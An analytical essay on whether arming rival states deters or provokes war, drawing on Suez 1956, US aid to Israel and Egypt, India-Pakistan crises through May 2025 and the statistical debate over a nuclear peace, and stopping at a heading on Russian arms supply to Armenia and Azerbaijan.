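In February 1955 Israeli troops attacked Gaza, then under Egyptian control, and killed 38 Egyptian soldiers. +972 Magazine's *The war that cemented Israel’s place in the Middle East*, a critical account of Israeli policy, says the raid ended Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's hopes for a peace deal and drove him to look for arms. American officials were prepared to sell him weapons they described as strictly defensive, which JTA's *U.S., Britain appeal to Russia not to encourage Arab-Israel arms race* valued at about $10 million.

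In September 1955, the Soviet Union offered far more, agreeing through Czechoslovakia to sell Egypt modern weapons that Levey values at $250 million. The Western committee could limit supplies only while no major producer outside it was willing to sell, so this deal made the committee's efforts irrelevant.

American intelligence agencies assessed the consequences that autumn in a secret paper, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*. The deal would shrink Israel's lead in tank numbers, make Egypt's air force clearly superior to Israel's in numbers and quality, and enable Egypt to harass Israeli shipping. But the analysts thought that even in the best conditions, Egypt would probably need at least a year after delivery before its units could use most of the equipment effectively. Until then, Israel would almost certainly win a war, and could take all of Arab-controlled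 Palestine along with parts of Egypt, Syria and Lebanon.

The analysts wrote that the deal had "substantially increased the risk" of an Israeli preventive war, possibly within a few months. They added that Israel couldn't afford the arms race the deal might start, a motive for war that Powell's work on the price of weapons would lead us to expect.

The same analysts didn't think Egypt had bought the weapons mainly to attack. They thought it felt acutely vulnerable to Israeli raids and invasion, and wanted to repair its army's morale and show its independence from both Cold War blocs. They still expected the arms to make Egypt more militant. This is close to a textbook case of the security dilemma. Israel raided Gaza, Egypt bought jets partly because it feared more raids, and Israel then had to plan for an enemy with jets.

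According to the estimate, the United States could almost certainly prevent war by making it unmistakably clear that it would use any means necessary to halt aggression by either side. The 1950 promise wasn't enough, because neither the Israelis nor the Arabs were likely to believe that Washington would intervene against Israel.

Washington tried instead to work out a balance. By March 1956 it had still not agreed to Israel's request for about $50 million of arms, including jet fighters. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)* explains that if the United States helped Israel stay superior, the Arab states might move closer to Moscow, and the West might lose Arab oil and some of its air bases. If Washington refused Israel any arms, Israel would have no defense against Egypt's new weapons. Hoover therefore asked the Pentagon to calculate what arms would bring Israel into a "standoff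 position" with the Arab countries.

France was less patient with the rationing. In late 1955 it had sold Israel 25 guided missiles without telling the committee, over the objections of the American and British ambassadors in Paris, and in April 1956 it began sending modern arms in large quantities. The United States, still unwilling to sell Israel its own jets, encouraged Canada to sell some. Egypt had already avoided the rationing by finding a supplier outside the agreement, and now the governments that had made the agreement were helping Israel avoid it too.

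### Was Suez a preventive war?

Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956, and Britain and France soon joined. The attack looks preventive, since it came thirteen months after the Czech deal, roughly when Egypt might have been starting to master its new equipment. Shlaim's history of the origins of the Arab-Israeli wars, *The Middle East* (1996), says the deal began to shift the Israeli cabinet toward striking first.

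Laron (2009), in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, disputes the usual account that Israel fought because it feared an imminent Egyptian attack. Czechoslovak and Soviet reports show that the Egyptian army had serious trouble absorbing the weapons. Even after the deal, Israeli military intelligence considered that army no match for Israel's.

This is strong evidence that Israel did not fear an imminent Egyptian attack. It is weaker evidence against a preventive motive, because a state considering preventive war normally believes it would win now. To judge that motive, we would need to know what Israeli leaders expected for 1958 or 1960 and how much they knew about Egypt's problems with the equipment.

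By the summer of 1956 French deliveries were rearming Israel too, so its advantage was no longer shrinking as the American analysts had feared. *Israeli foreign policy and the arms race in the Middle East 1950-1960* (2001) identifies five phases in the decade's arms race, with the Czech deal as only one of several shifts in the balance, and dates the fifth phase from the French agreements. The French weapons gave Israel less reason to fear the future, but they also improved its chances in a war that autumn.

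Israel also had grievances that no delivery of arms to either side would have settled. Egypt had closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli shipping and was sending guerrillas across the border. Before the American estimate was written, David Ben-Gurion, soon to be prime minister again, had announced that Israel would use force if necessary to end the blockade.

Eden, by then Britain's prime minister, wanted Nasser gone, especially after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. The French resented Nasser for arming rebels in Algeria. In Shlaim's account, Britain, France and Israel agreed on a plan of attack at a secret meeting on 22 October, and their converging plans were the crucial factor in the war. Britain and France had promised in 1950 to act against anyone preparing to violate a frontier, but in 1956 they helped plan such a violation themselves. The attack stopped mainly because of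 pressure from the United States.

Israel did not launch a war in the winter of 1955–56, when American analysts thought the danger was greatest and Egypt's new weapons were least usable. It waited until it had French arms and two great powers as allies. The Czech deal probably made Israeli leaders more willing to fight, but it doesn't explain the timing, and there might have been no war in October 1956 without the Suez Canal dispute.

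### Whose weapons restrained whom

The superpowers kept arming the region for another 35 years. Kinsella and Tillema (1995), in *Arms and Aggression in the Middle East*, asked whether superpower weapons made the recipients more or less likely to send forces into other countries. They identified military interventions between 1948 and 1991 from a database of overt interventions, and arms deliveries from the registers of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

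They used Poisson regression, a method for counts of events such as interventions per year. In simplified form, the model is:

expected interventions = exp(*a* + *b* × American arms + *c* × Soviet arms)

If *b* is negative, each extra unit of American arms reduces the expected number of interventions by a fixed percentage. If *b* were −0.1, for example, one more unit would reduce the expected number by about 10 percent. If *c* were 0.1, one more unit of Soviet arms would raise it by about 11 percent.

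Kinsella and Tillema found that American arms for Israel restrained military aggression by both Israel and its Arab rivals, while Soviet arms for Egypt and Syria increased it. They attribute the Soviet result less to any active promotion of conflict than to Moscow's inability to restrain its clients. In his later work, Kinsella put more weight on the political support that came with Soviet weapons.

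Mayer and Rotte (1999), in *Arms and Aggression in the Middle East, 1948-1991*, confirmed only half of this result. They reanalyzed the same data with a model in which the effect of a shipment can change as weapons accumulate in the region. They again found that American arms made intervention less likely, but they found no effect from Soviet arms. The American effect also weakened as the total stock of supplied weapons grew, so a supplier couldn't expect each new delivery to produce the same restraint.

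The surviving half is hard to reconcile with the case for equal supply, because the stabilizing weapons went to one side, usually the stronger one. That fits Organski's view of preponderance better than it fits balance-of-power theory. The American arms relationship with Israel developed only in the 1960s, and Egypt left the conflict in 1979, so some of the decline in interventions that coincides with American arms might be due to the peace treaty.

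American weapons may have restrained their owners during the Cold War, but more recent history gives little reason to think they generally do. Petti (2021) found in *No Clean Hands* that the United States armed five of the six most interventionist powers in the Middle East. Petti concludes that regional instability leads to interventions more often than the reverse, and doesn't blame the weapons.

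### Arming both sides of a peace

Egypt and Israel fought five wars between 1948 and 1973. They signed a peace treaty in 1979, and the United States backed it with military and economic aid to both, roughly three dollars for Israel to every two for Egypt. Since 1987 Egypt's military aid has been about $1.3 billion a year, although Washington has sometimes withheld part of it over human rights. Congress has never adjusted that figure for inflation, so it now buys less than half of what it did in 1987.

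US military aid to Israel has grown over three successive ten-year agreements, which the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026) describes. The last column below compares them with Egypt's $1.3 billion.

| Fiscal years | Military aid promised to Israel | Average per year | Dollars for Israel per dollar for Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | $21.3 billion | $2.1 billion | 1.6 |
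| 2009–2018 | $30 billion | $3.0 billion | 2.3 |
| 2019–2028 | $38 billion, including $5 billion for missile defense | $3.8 billion | 2.9 |

Wartime aid has greatly widened the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025), aid to Israel totaled $12.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, almost ten times Egypt's usual grant. Hartung (2025) counts $21.7 billion in military aid to Israel in the two years after the Hamas attacks of October 2023.

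The inequality is deliberate American policy, which has long been to preserve Israel's "qualitative military edge", and Congress has written this into law. Before exporting weapons to any other country in the Middle East, the administration must determine that the sale won't harm that edge. A 2008 statute defines the edge as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat, from a single state, a coalition or a non-state group, while suffering minimal damage and casualties. This definition revives the old practice of measuring Israel against all its neighbors at once, and adds the requirement that Israel be able to win with minimal losses. Egypt flies American F-16s, as Israel does, but for decades Washington refused to sell it the medium-range air-to-air missiles that Israel's F-16s carry.

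So although both rivals get American weapons, this has never been symmetric access in the full sense.

### How much of the peace do the arms explain?

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and Egypt went to war in 1973 to start getting it back. Under the treaty, Israel withdrew completely by April 1982. In the bargaining model, the withdrawal changed how the disputed territory was divided, not the odds of winning a war over it. Egypt was still the weaker side, but it no longer had a large territorial claim worth fighting for, which could by itself explain most of the peace.

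The treaty also makes a surprise attack difficult. Egypt may keep up to 22,000 troops in the part of Sinai nearest the canal and lightly armed border units in the middle, but only civilian police along the Israeli border. Israel may not station tanks in a narrow strip on its own side. An independent body, the Multinational Force and Observers, has monitored these limits since 1982. An attacking army would first have to cross a desert under observation, which reduces the advantage of striking first. Israel has let Egypt exceed the limits to fight insurgents, so the two governments have adjusted the arrangement without abandoning it.

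Israel's border with Syria gives some idea of what arming both sides adds, because the two countries had no common arms supplier. Syria received Soviet weapons, never signed a peace treaty and never recovered the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Yet separating the two armies in 1974, with UN observers between them, kept one of the region's most dangerous borders mostly quiet for almost four decades. This peace was weaker than the one between Israel and Egypt, since Syria and Israel fought in Lebanon in 1982.

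In October 2013, after a military takeover in Cairo, the United States suspended deliveries of major weapons to Egypt until March 2015. Egypt turned to France and Russia for combat aircraft but kept its peace treaty with Israel. If American arms had been the main reason Egypt kept the peace, its commitment should have weakened at least somewhat when those deliveries stopped. But this is a mild test, because everyone expected the suspension to be temporary.

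The arms probably mattered more in making the bargain acceptable. Israel received weapons to compensate for giving up territory that protected it from invasion. Egypt broke with the other Arab states, which expelled it from the Arab League for a decade, but its officers gained a supplier to replace the Soviet Union, with which Egypt had already fallen out. This resembles the old European custom of compensation that Fearon describes, except that a third party paid.

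A common supplier might also keep the peace by threatening to cut off whichever side starts a war. Both countries still depend on American parts and maintenance, so the threat would be serious, but recent experience suggests it has limits. In May 2024 the Biden administration paused a shipment of heavy bombs over concern about their use in Rafah, in southern Gaza. Israel launched major ground operations there anyway, although the American secretary of state argued that they were more restrained than Israel had originally planned. Congress had already approved billions in extra aid, and many of its members objected to the pause. Cohen and Hoffman call the underlying problem reverse leverage, in which the supplier's own security comes to depend on the recipient's success, making the next request harder to refuse.

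Washington would presumably react more strongly to an attack on Egypt than it did to the war in Gaza. Still, a supplier that finds it this hard to withhold one kind of bomb can't be sure of controlling either side in a major crisis.

### Ending the grants

The current agreement with Israel runs to 2028, and both governments now want to move away from grants. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu says Israel has "come of age" and has called for a phase-out. President Trump announced an immediate halt, but the negotiators seem to be planning something slower. i24NEWS's *US military aid to Israel set to be halved in 2028* (2026), citing the Israeli outlet Ynet, reported in November that the aid would end in 2033. The word "halved" is a little misleading. The Sentinel's *US-Israel security pact set to halve direct military aid post-2028* (2026) explains that the total would fall by roughly half because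 the next agreement would last five years instead of ten, like earlier ones. Open Magazine's *US-Israel Security Pact May Halve Direct Military Aid After 2028* (2026) adds that current levels would continue through 2028 and that joint work on air and missile defense would grow.

Simon (2026) argues in *The Disappearing Aid Check* that ending grants to Israel would not end American military assistance. Israel's combat aircraft are almost all American, and its missile defenses rely on American help, so it would depend on the United States for years even if it paid for everything itself. The legal protection of Israel's military edge applies to sales to its neighbors and doesn't depend on the grants.

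Egypt may have more to lose than Israel if aid ends. The Congressional Research Service warns that if Israel's aid ends, Arab governments at peace with Israel may find it harder to argue for their own. Israel is rich enough to buy the same weapons with its own money, while Egypt would struggle to replace $1.3 billion a year. Ending both grants would therefore look even-handed but would probably widen the military gap between the two countries. The evidence from Sinai suggests that a wider gap needn't endanger the peace as long as Egypt keeps its territory and both sides keep to the troop limits.

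## India and Pakistan: matching arsenals and repeated crises

India and Pakistan have had no settlement like the return of Sinai. Both claim all of Kashmir, each controls part of it, and they have fought over it on and off since 1947. Over that time they have become more evenly matched. For decades Pakistan relied on outside suppliers to narrow the military gap with India, which is much larger. Both countries have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998, and they have still had a crisis every few years.

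### Suppliers and two wars

The United States signed a military aid agreement with Pakistan in 1954 and over the next decade supplied tanks, jet fighters and bombers. It wanted an ally against the Soviet Union and China, while Pakistan mainly worried about India. President Eisenhower assured India that he would act against any recipient that used American arms for aggression, much as the three Western powers had promised in the Middle East.

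India bought most of its weapons from Britain and France until the early 1960s, when it ordered MiG-21 fighters from the Soviet Union. China then beat India badly in a border war in late 1962, and India began a large military expansion with help from the Soviet Union and, on a smaller scale, the United States and Britain.

In August 1965 Pakistan sent armed infiltrators into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping to start an uprising, and followed them with American-made tanks. India attacked toward Lahore, and the war ended in a stalemate in September. The timing fits a preventive war. Pakistan already had its American equipment while India was still expanding its military, so Pakistan could expect its position to get worse. But its leaders also badly misjudged how Kashmiris and Indians would react, and overconfidence may explain the decision to attack as much as fear of the future does.

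Washington responded by cutting off arms to both countries. This hurt Pakistan far more, because most of its modern weapons were American, while India had Soviet and British suppliers as well as its own factories. Pakistan turned to China. By the early 2000s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Selling arms to India and Pakistan*, Russia provided 72 percent of India's imported weapons and China nearly a third of Pakistan's. By then, no single government could have controlled the arms supply to both sides. The Center for International Policy's *Arms Without Leverage* argues that Washington can't determine India's military posture today by selling or withholding arms, because India buys from many countries and increasingly builds its own weapons.

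The 1971 war began as a civil war. Pakistan's army cracked down on the Bengali independence movement in the country's eastern half, and millions of refugees fled to India. India backed the rebels, signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in August, and in December defeated Pakistan's forces in the east within two weeks. East Pakistan became Bangladesh. It is hard to blame arms shipments for this war. But India's preponderance made a decisive war look like an acceptable risk, whereas Organski's argument would suggest that it should have kept the peace.

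The political scientist T. V. Paul attributes the rivalry's persistence to "truncated power asymmetry". India is much stronger overall, but Pakistan has made up part of the difference with allies, imported weapons and, later, nuclear arms, so India has never been able to impose a settlement. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, put Pakistan's average strength at less than 20 percent of India's on the standard capability index. That gap is wide, but probably smaller than the ten-to-one advantage that Weede found necessary to keep Asian neighbors at peace.

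### Did arming one side help or hurt?

Sanjian (2003), in *Arms Transfers, Military Balances, and Interstate Relations*, asked whether arms deliveries that widen or narrow the military gap between two rivals lead them to cooperate or quarrel. He studied American, Soviet and other deliveries to India and Pakistan from 1950 to 1991. He measured political relations between the two governments, a broader outcome than whether they went to war.

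He built three "fuzzy systems" models. A fuzzy model can treat the military gap in a given year as partly wide and partly narrow, rather than one or the other, and its forecast blends the rules for both cases. In an invented example, the gap is 70 percent wide and 30 percent narrow. Suppose that under a balance-of-power rule, relations worsen by 2 points when the gap is wide and improve by 1 point when it is narrow. The blended forecast is −2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3, a decline of 1.1 points. A power-transition rule reverses the expectations, with relations improving by 1 point when the gap is wide and worsening by 2 when it is narrow. Its forecast for the same year is an improvement of 0.1 points. An earlier version, in Sanjian (1995), *A Fuzzy Systems Model of Arms Transfer Outcomes*, worked forward one year at a time, so that each year's relations became part of the starting point for the next.

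The model that combined both theories performed best, and the history suggests this is because neither theory alone fits every year. Pakistan, the weaker side, attacked in 1965 after American arms had brought it closer to India's strength, as power transition theory would predict. In 1971 India used its advantage over Pakistan, which fits balance-of-power theory. India was then clearly dominant for the rest of the period and the two didn't fight another full war, which again favors power transition theory.

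This evidence is modest because it covers one pair of countries over four decades, and a model that can draw on two theories usually has more ways to fit past events. It also does little to help a supplier predict which theory will apply to the next shipment.

Sanjian's results on the suppliers were less conclusive. Soviet shipments were consistent with power transition theory, while the United States and the other suppliers generally behaved as balancers. Cold War alliances could have produced the same pattern even if neither superpower was thinking about stability in South Asia, since the Soviet Union was aligned with India, the stronger country, and the United States with Pakistan, the weaker one.

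### The stability-instability paradox

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. India had already tested a device in 1974, and researchers often count Pakistan as a nuclear state from about 1990.

The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, by the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar, cites recent estimates of about 180 warheads for India and 170 for Pakistan. The arsenals are nearly equal, but the two governments plan to use them differently. India says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan threatens to use them to offset India's conventional advantage at every level of conflict, and has built a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, for use against an invading army.

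Margulies and Sullivan, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, set out the usual explanation for why nuclear-armed countries still fight. Each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither can expect to gain from starting a nuclear war, and neither will threaten the other's survival. But for the same reason, neither can credibly threaten nuclear war over a border post or a raid. Nuclear weapons therefore deter attacks on vital interests and leave smaller disputes to conventional forces. If both sides also believe that a small fight will stay small, they have less reason to avoid one.

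A second version of the argument depends on nearly the opposite assumption. In Powell's later model of nuclear brinkmanship, which Bailo and Goldsmith summarize, using more conventional force improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. That risk discourages India from using its full army, so Pakistan can start small fights that the threat of a large Indian counterattack would otherwise deter.

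An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of nuclear war can rule out a major offensive but still permit a limited strike. Suppose India would lose 10,000 units in a nuclear war. A major offensive would gain it 10 units but carry a 0.2 percent risk of nuclear war, for an expected loss of 20, so it isn't worthwhile. A limited strike would gain only 2 units but carry a 0.01 percent risk, for an expected loss of 1, so it is worthwhile.

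The versions have different implications for policy. If small wars happen because nuclear deterrence is too stable, making it slightly less stable should prevent some of them. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, supports this with a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly lowers the probability of conventional war, but the wars that remain are more likely to be nuclear. If small wars happen because the weaker side exploits nuclear risk, adding more risk could make things worse. Nuclear weapons also don't necessarily let states spend less on conventional forces. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds that states may need larger conventional forces for deterrence once they account for the risk of nuclear escalation.

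### From Kargil to Balakot

| Crisis | What set it off | Where India used force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized heights on India's side of the Line of Control | Only on its own side of the line | Pakistan withdrew after more than 1,000 deaths |
| 2001–02 | Attack on the Indian parliament | Nowhere, despite a huge mobilization | Both armies stood down |
| 2016 | Attack on an Indian army base at Uri | Just across the Line of Control | No major Pakistani reply |
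| 2019 | Bombing that killed 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama | Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory | Pakistan hit back, then returned a captured pilot |
| May 2025 | Massacre of tourists at Pahalgam | Across Pakistan, including air bases | Ceasefire after four days |

Kargil looks like a clear example of the paradox. Pakistan started the conflict a year after the tests, and India refused to cross the Line of Control despite having the larger army. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why full-scale war did not follow.

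The evidence about why India held back is thin, though. Bailo and Goldsmith compare the views of two leading scholars of the conflict. S. Paul Kapur quotes India's army chief at the time, who said India held back because it needed international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have restrained a nationalist government facing an election. He infers that Pakistan's bomb must have restrained it, but concedes that no public statement proves this. The two explanations can't both be fully right, and the available records don't settle the question.

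Whether the bomb emboldened Pakistan is just as contested. Panda and Narang think it did temporarily, leading Pakistan to pursue its existing aims more vigorously but without better results. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes this reading of Kargil. Pakistan sent infiltrators across the same line in 1965, when it had no nuclear weapons, which supports the skeptics' view.

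The standoff of 2001–02 is better evidence that matching arsenals restrain rivals than that they embolden them. India mobilized after the parliament attack, and by June 2002 the two countries "seemed on the threshold of war", according to a volume from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. India then demobilized without attacking. It also refrained from military strikes after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008.

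But India didn't accept this as a permanent limit. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes India's search for ways to punish Pakistan without provoking nuclear use. One was the Cold Start doctrine, a plan to seize some territory quickly and trade it for concessions. Pakistan developed the Nasr missile to counter such an attack. In 2016 India sent soldiers across the Line of Control, and in 2019 it bombed a site in Pakistan proper for the first time since 1971.

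The early crises, then, fit the second version of the paradox, with India holding back for fear of escalation. The later ones look more like the first version, with India increasingly confident that it can fight a limited war. The nuclear balance was roughly even throughout, so something else must have changed, probably India's weapons and its leaders' beliefs about how much Pakistan would tolerate.

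### May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers between the two countries. Pakistan denied involvement, and according to the Belfer Center, India shared no evidence.

On the night of 6–7 May, India struck nine sites. The Tribune's *Op Sindoor enforced our red lines* (2026), an Indian account, says the sites included the headquarters of two militant groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba in Muridke and Jaish-e-Mohammed in Bahawalpur. Both towns are in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, well away from the disputed territory. India claimed to have killed over 100 militants, and Pakistan reported 31 civilian deaths.

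A large air battle followed. According to Akhtar, more than 40 Pakistani fighters confronted more than 80 Indian aircraft, and Pakistan shot down five. India later admitted losing jets, without saying how many, and claimed to have shot down Pakistani aircraft. Over the next three days the two sides fired missiles and drones at each other, and by 10 May each was hitting the other's air bases.

The Stimson Center notes that some of the weapons had never been used in combat anywhere. It lists French, Israeli and jointly developed Russian-Indian weapons reportedly used by India, and Chinese missiles and Turkish drones used by Pakistan. Missiles and drones let each side hit targets deep in the other's territory without risking pilots. They also made it harder to judge who was stronger, as the analyst Christopher Clary warned during the fighting. In Fearon's model, this kind of uncertainty is a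 cause of war.

The most alarming strike was on Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of Pakistan's military in Rawalpindi. American officials reportedly worried that Pakistan would see it as an attack on its nuclear command. Neither side seems to have raised its nuclear alert level, and both kept to a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. But the first version of the paradox requires both sides to know where the nuclear threshold is, and this strike suggests that they were partly guessing.

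The fighting stopped on 10 May. The two armies' operations chiefs negotiated over a hotline, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Pakistan's army chief and Vice President JD Vance called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Pakistan credited the Americans with helping to end the fighting, but India did not. The Stimson Center also warns that leaders may take bigger risks at the start of the next war if they expect outsiders to stop it in time.

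### The view a year later

India's chief of defense staff, General Anil Chauhan, effectively described the paradox when he drew lessons from these events. He said in an August 2025 speech, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), that governments were readier to use force because short conflicts could now achieve political objectives. He added that precision strikes do little collateral damage, "hence the cost of war for nations is less".

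Indian analysts disagreed about whether Operation Sindoor had worked. In *New doctrines, old dangers*, the former diplomat Bisaria credits India with a credible new doctrine of "controlled escalation" but considers the truce fragile. The Takshashila Institution's *An Honest Anniversary* (2026) judges the strikes precise and competent but distinguishes this from the political result, which favored Pakistan. By the spring of 2026, Pakistan's army chief had become the main foreign mediator for the United States in its war with Iran. The Wire's *If Operation Sindoor Produced a Winner, It Wasn't India* asks why a much larger and better-equipped military failed to get a decisive result. Experts quoted in Arab News' *One year after deadly clashes, experts say India 'failed' to deter Pakistan* call the operation a failure.

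Pakistani writers were more confident about the outcome but no less worried about the future. Dawn warned that much of Pakistan's military infrastructure lies close to the border, so conventional strikes in a future war could hit sites connected to its nuclear deterrent much earlier. It expected nuclear stability to coexist with more instability below the nuclear level. *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia?* (The Friday Times, 2026) still applied the same paradox in November. An essay in South Asian Voices, Stimson's regional magazine, blames India's overconfidence in limited war and concludes that "parity alone does not guarantee stability".

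Asia Times (2026) found that tensions were still high and risked escalating further. The BBC's *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds* reported almost no formal diplomacy, a closed border, suspended trade and a water treaty still on hold.

It is too early to say whether the strikes deterred anyone. The major crises since 2002 came three to eight years apart, so a year without another exchange of missiles would be unsurprising even if the strikes had deterred no one.

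### How nuclear weapons made war 2.7 million times less likely

One pair of countries can't show what nuclear symmetry does in general. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) used data on pairs of states worldwide and found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one side had nuclear weapons, and that the odds of war dropped steeply when both did. Nuclear weapons also seemed to allow more risk-taking in smaller disputes, which supported the stability-instability paradox.

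In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) pointed out that the earlier work implied pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Their own analysis found no significant effect on war or smaller conflicts when both sides had nuclear weapons. When only one side had them, low-level conflict was more common, but war was not. Bell and Miller attribute this to nuclear states expanding their interests after getting the bomb, not to their using it as a shield for attacks on stronger neighbors.

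No amount of history could really support a figure like 2.7 million. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the raw counts behind it:

| | Years with war | Years without war |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both had nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

Statisticians call the zero in this table separation, because one variable perfectly predicts the outcome. A standard regression estimates the effect that makes the observed data most likely. A thousandfold reduction in risk fits a record of no wars very well, a millionfold reduction fits slightly better, and an infinite reduction fits best. The software tries larger and larger reductions until the improvements become too small to matter, then reports the last one. The figure of 2.7 million, which corresponds to a logistic regression coefficient of about −14.8, is roughly where the software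 stopped.

The other pairs had a war in about one of every 7,300 pair-years. If nuclear weapons had no effect and the nuclear pairs fought at that rate, their 805 pair-years would produce an average of 0.11 wars, and there would be about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. Pairs of nuclear states are more war-prone than the average pair, which includes many countries that would never fight. But their underlying risk would have to be around 27 times the average before the chance of seeing no wars fell to 5 percent.

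The comparison also depends on how researchers classify one small war, Kargil. Bailo and Goldsmith note that it crossed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, yet the counts above include no war between nuclear states. Including it would give nuclear pairs one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate of the other pairs.

### Later replies

Beiser-McGrath's work suggests that Bell and Miller's method was biased against finding a nuclear peace. To get a finite estimate, Bell and Miller used a penalized regression, which in the simplest case amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. This makes nuclear pairs look more prone to war than other pairs, although the data contain no wars within nuclear pairs. Half a war in 806 pair-years is a higher rate than 62.5 wars in about 455,000. Beiser-McGrath puts it at six times as high, using rounded rates; without rounding,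 it is about four and a half times as high. His calculation leaves out the other variables in Bell and Miller's analysis, so it doesn't overturn their result.

He recommends a different correction that never reverses the direction of the data. But with so little information, the answer depends largely on the researcher's assumption.

Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, offers a way to avoid choosing such an assumption. Under separation, the significance test that most researchers report can never detect an effect, however strong the evidence. A likelihood ratio test, which compares how well models with and without the effect fit the data, still works. For the simple table above, it gives a p-value of about 0.64, far above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. A full analysis would need to control for other causes of war, but the raw record doesn't establish whether nuclear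 symmetry prevents war.

Bailo and Goldsmith think both sides of the dispute made the wrong comparison, because looking at Botswana and Costa Rica can't show how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons. They used synthetic control, which combines several real cases into an artificial one, weighted to resemble the case being studied before the change. Their stand-in for a non-nuclear India and Pakistan was 57 percent Egypt and Israel, 32 percent Greece and Turkey, and 11 percent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped well above the level of the artificial pair.

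They found no such jump for China and India after 1988, or for North Korea and the United States after 2006. The Chinese-Indian result might still fit the theory, since neither side cared enough about the border to take large risks. North Korea is harder to reconcile with the theory because, like Pakistan in Powell's account, it is the weaker and more determined side. But they had only four years of data after its first nuclear test.

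Even the result for India and Pakistan looks shaky. More than half of the artificial pair consists of Egypt and Israel, which made peace in 1979, so some of the gap after 1990 may reflect the lack of a similar deal between India and Pakistan. The insurgency in Kashmir also began in the late 1980s, with local causes as well as Pakistani support. The conflict scale gives every year with at least 1,000 deaths the top fatality score, so Kargil gets the same score as the far bloodier war of 1971.

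How a study defines conflict may matter as much as its statistical method. Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, and find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. India has accused Pakistan of indirect conflict for decades. Militants began the violence in most of the crises since 1998, so a dataset that records only clashes between the two governments would omit their attacks and begin with India's response.

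## Armenia and Azerbaijan: one supplier arming two enemies

Russia came much closer to controlling the arms supply to Armenia and Azerbaijan than any outside government did with India and Pakistan. It armed both for years, and its officials said they were keeping the two at parity. Azerbaijan still ended up far stronger, and in 2020 and 2023 it used force to recover territory it had lost in the 1990s.

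The dispute was over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region of Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population. Fighting began in 1988, when both countries were still Soviet republics. In *The interstate armed conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan*, Ian Davis puts the toll by 1994 at about 30,000 dead and a million displaced. Russia then brokered a ceasefire that left Armenian forces holding Nagorno-Karabakh and seven surrounding districts. No member of the United Nations, including Armenia, recognized the breakaway republic there.

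Azerbaijan lost that war despite starting with far more equipment. It inherited 436 Soviet tanks to Armenia's 77, and 63 warplanes to Armenia's three, according to EVN Report, an Armenian magazine. But from 1993 Russian officers secretly sent Armenia tanks, artillery and Scud missiles, although President Boris Yeltsin had reportedly banned arms supplies to both countries that autumn. A retired Russian general later valued the shipments at $1 billion.

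Those deliveries then stopped for about a decade. By the time Russia resumed arming Armenia on a large scale in 2009, Azerbaijan had become a customer too.

### The case for selling to both

The clearest official statement came in July 2016 from Alexander Fomin, who ran the Russian agency in charge of arms exports. TASS's *Russia maintains parity in arms supply to Armenia, Azerbaijan* (2016) reports him saying that Russia aimed for parity overall and in the number and quality of major weapons each side got. He also said that conflicts begin even when one side is better armed, which may be a reason not to rely on one side's superiority to prevent war but hardly shows that parity would work better.

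Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin told a radio station that April that supplying both countries created a balance, which was a "deterring factor", according to TASS. He said that if Russia left, others would move in and cause a bloodbath. AP's *Russia defends selling arms to both Azerbaijan and Armenia* quotes Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev predicting that the two countries would otherwise buy equally deadly weapons elsewhere, and that the balance might collapse.

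Russia also had its own reasons to want a balance. A 2013 commentary from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, notes that Russia had treaty obligations to Armenia, so if war broke out it might have to fight an army carrying weapons it had sold. In the intended system, as the commentary describes it, Azerbaijan paid market prices and Russia gave Armenia cheap or free equipment to compensate. If Azerbaijan bought 200 modern T-90 tanks, for instance, Armenia might get 300 older T-72s to upgrade, in effect paid for by Azerbaijan.

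Armenians were less impressed. One news site, which Eurasianet quotes, complained that Russia's alliance was observing parity between a member and a non-member.

### How supply to both became eight to one

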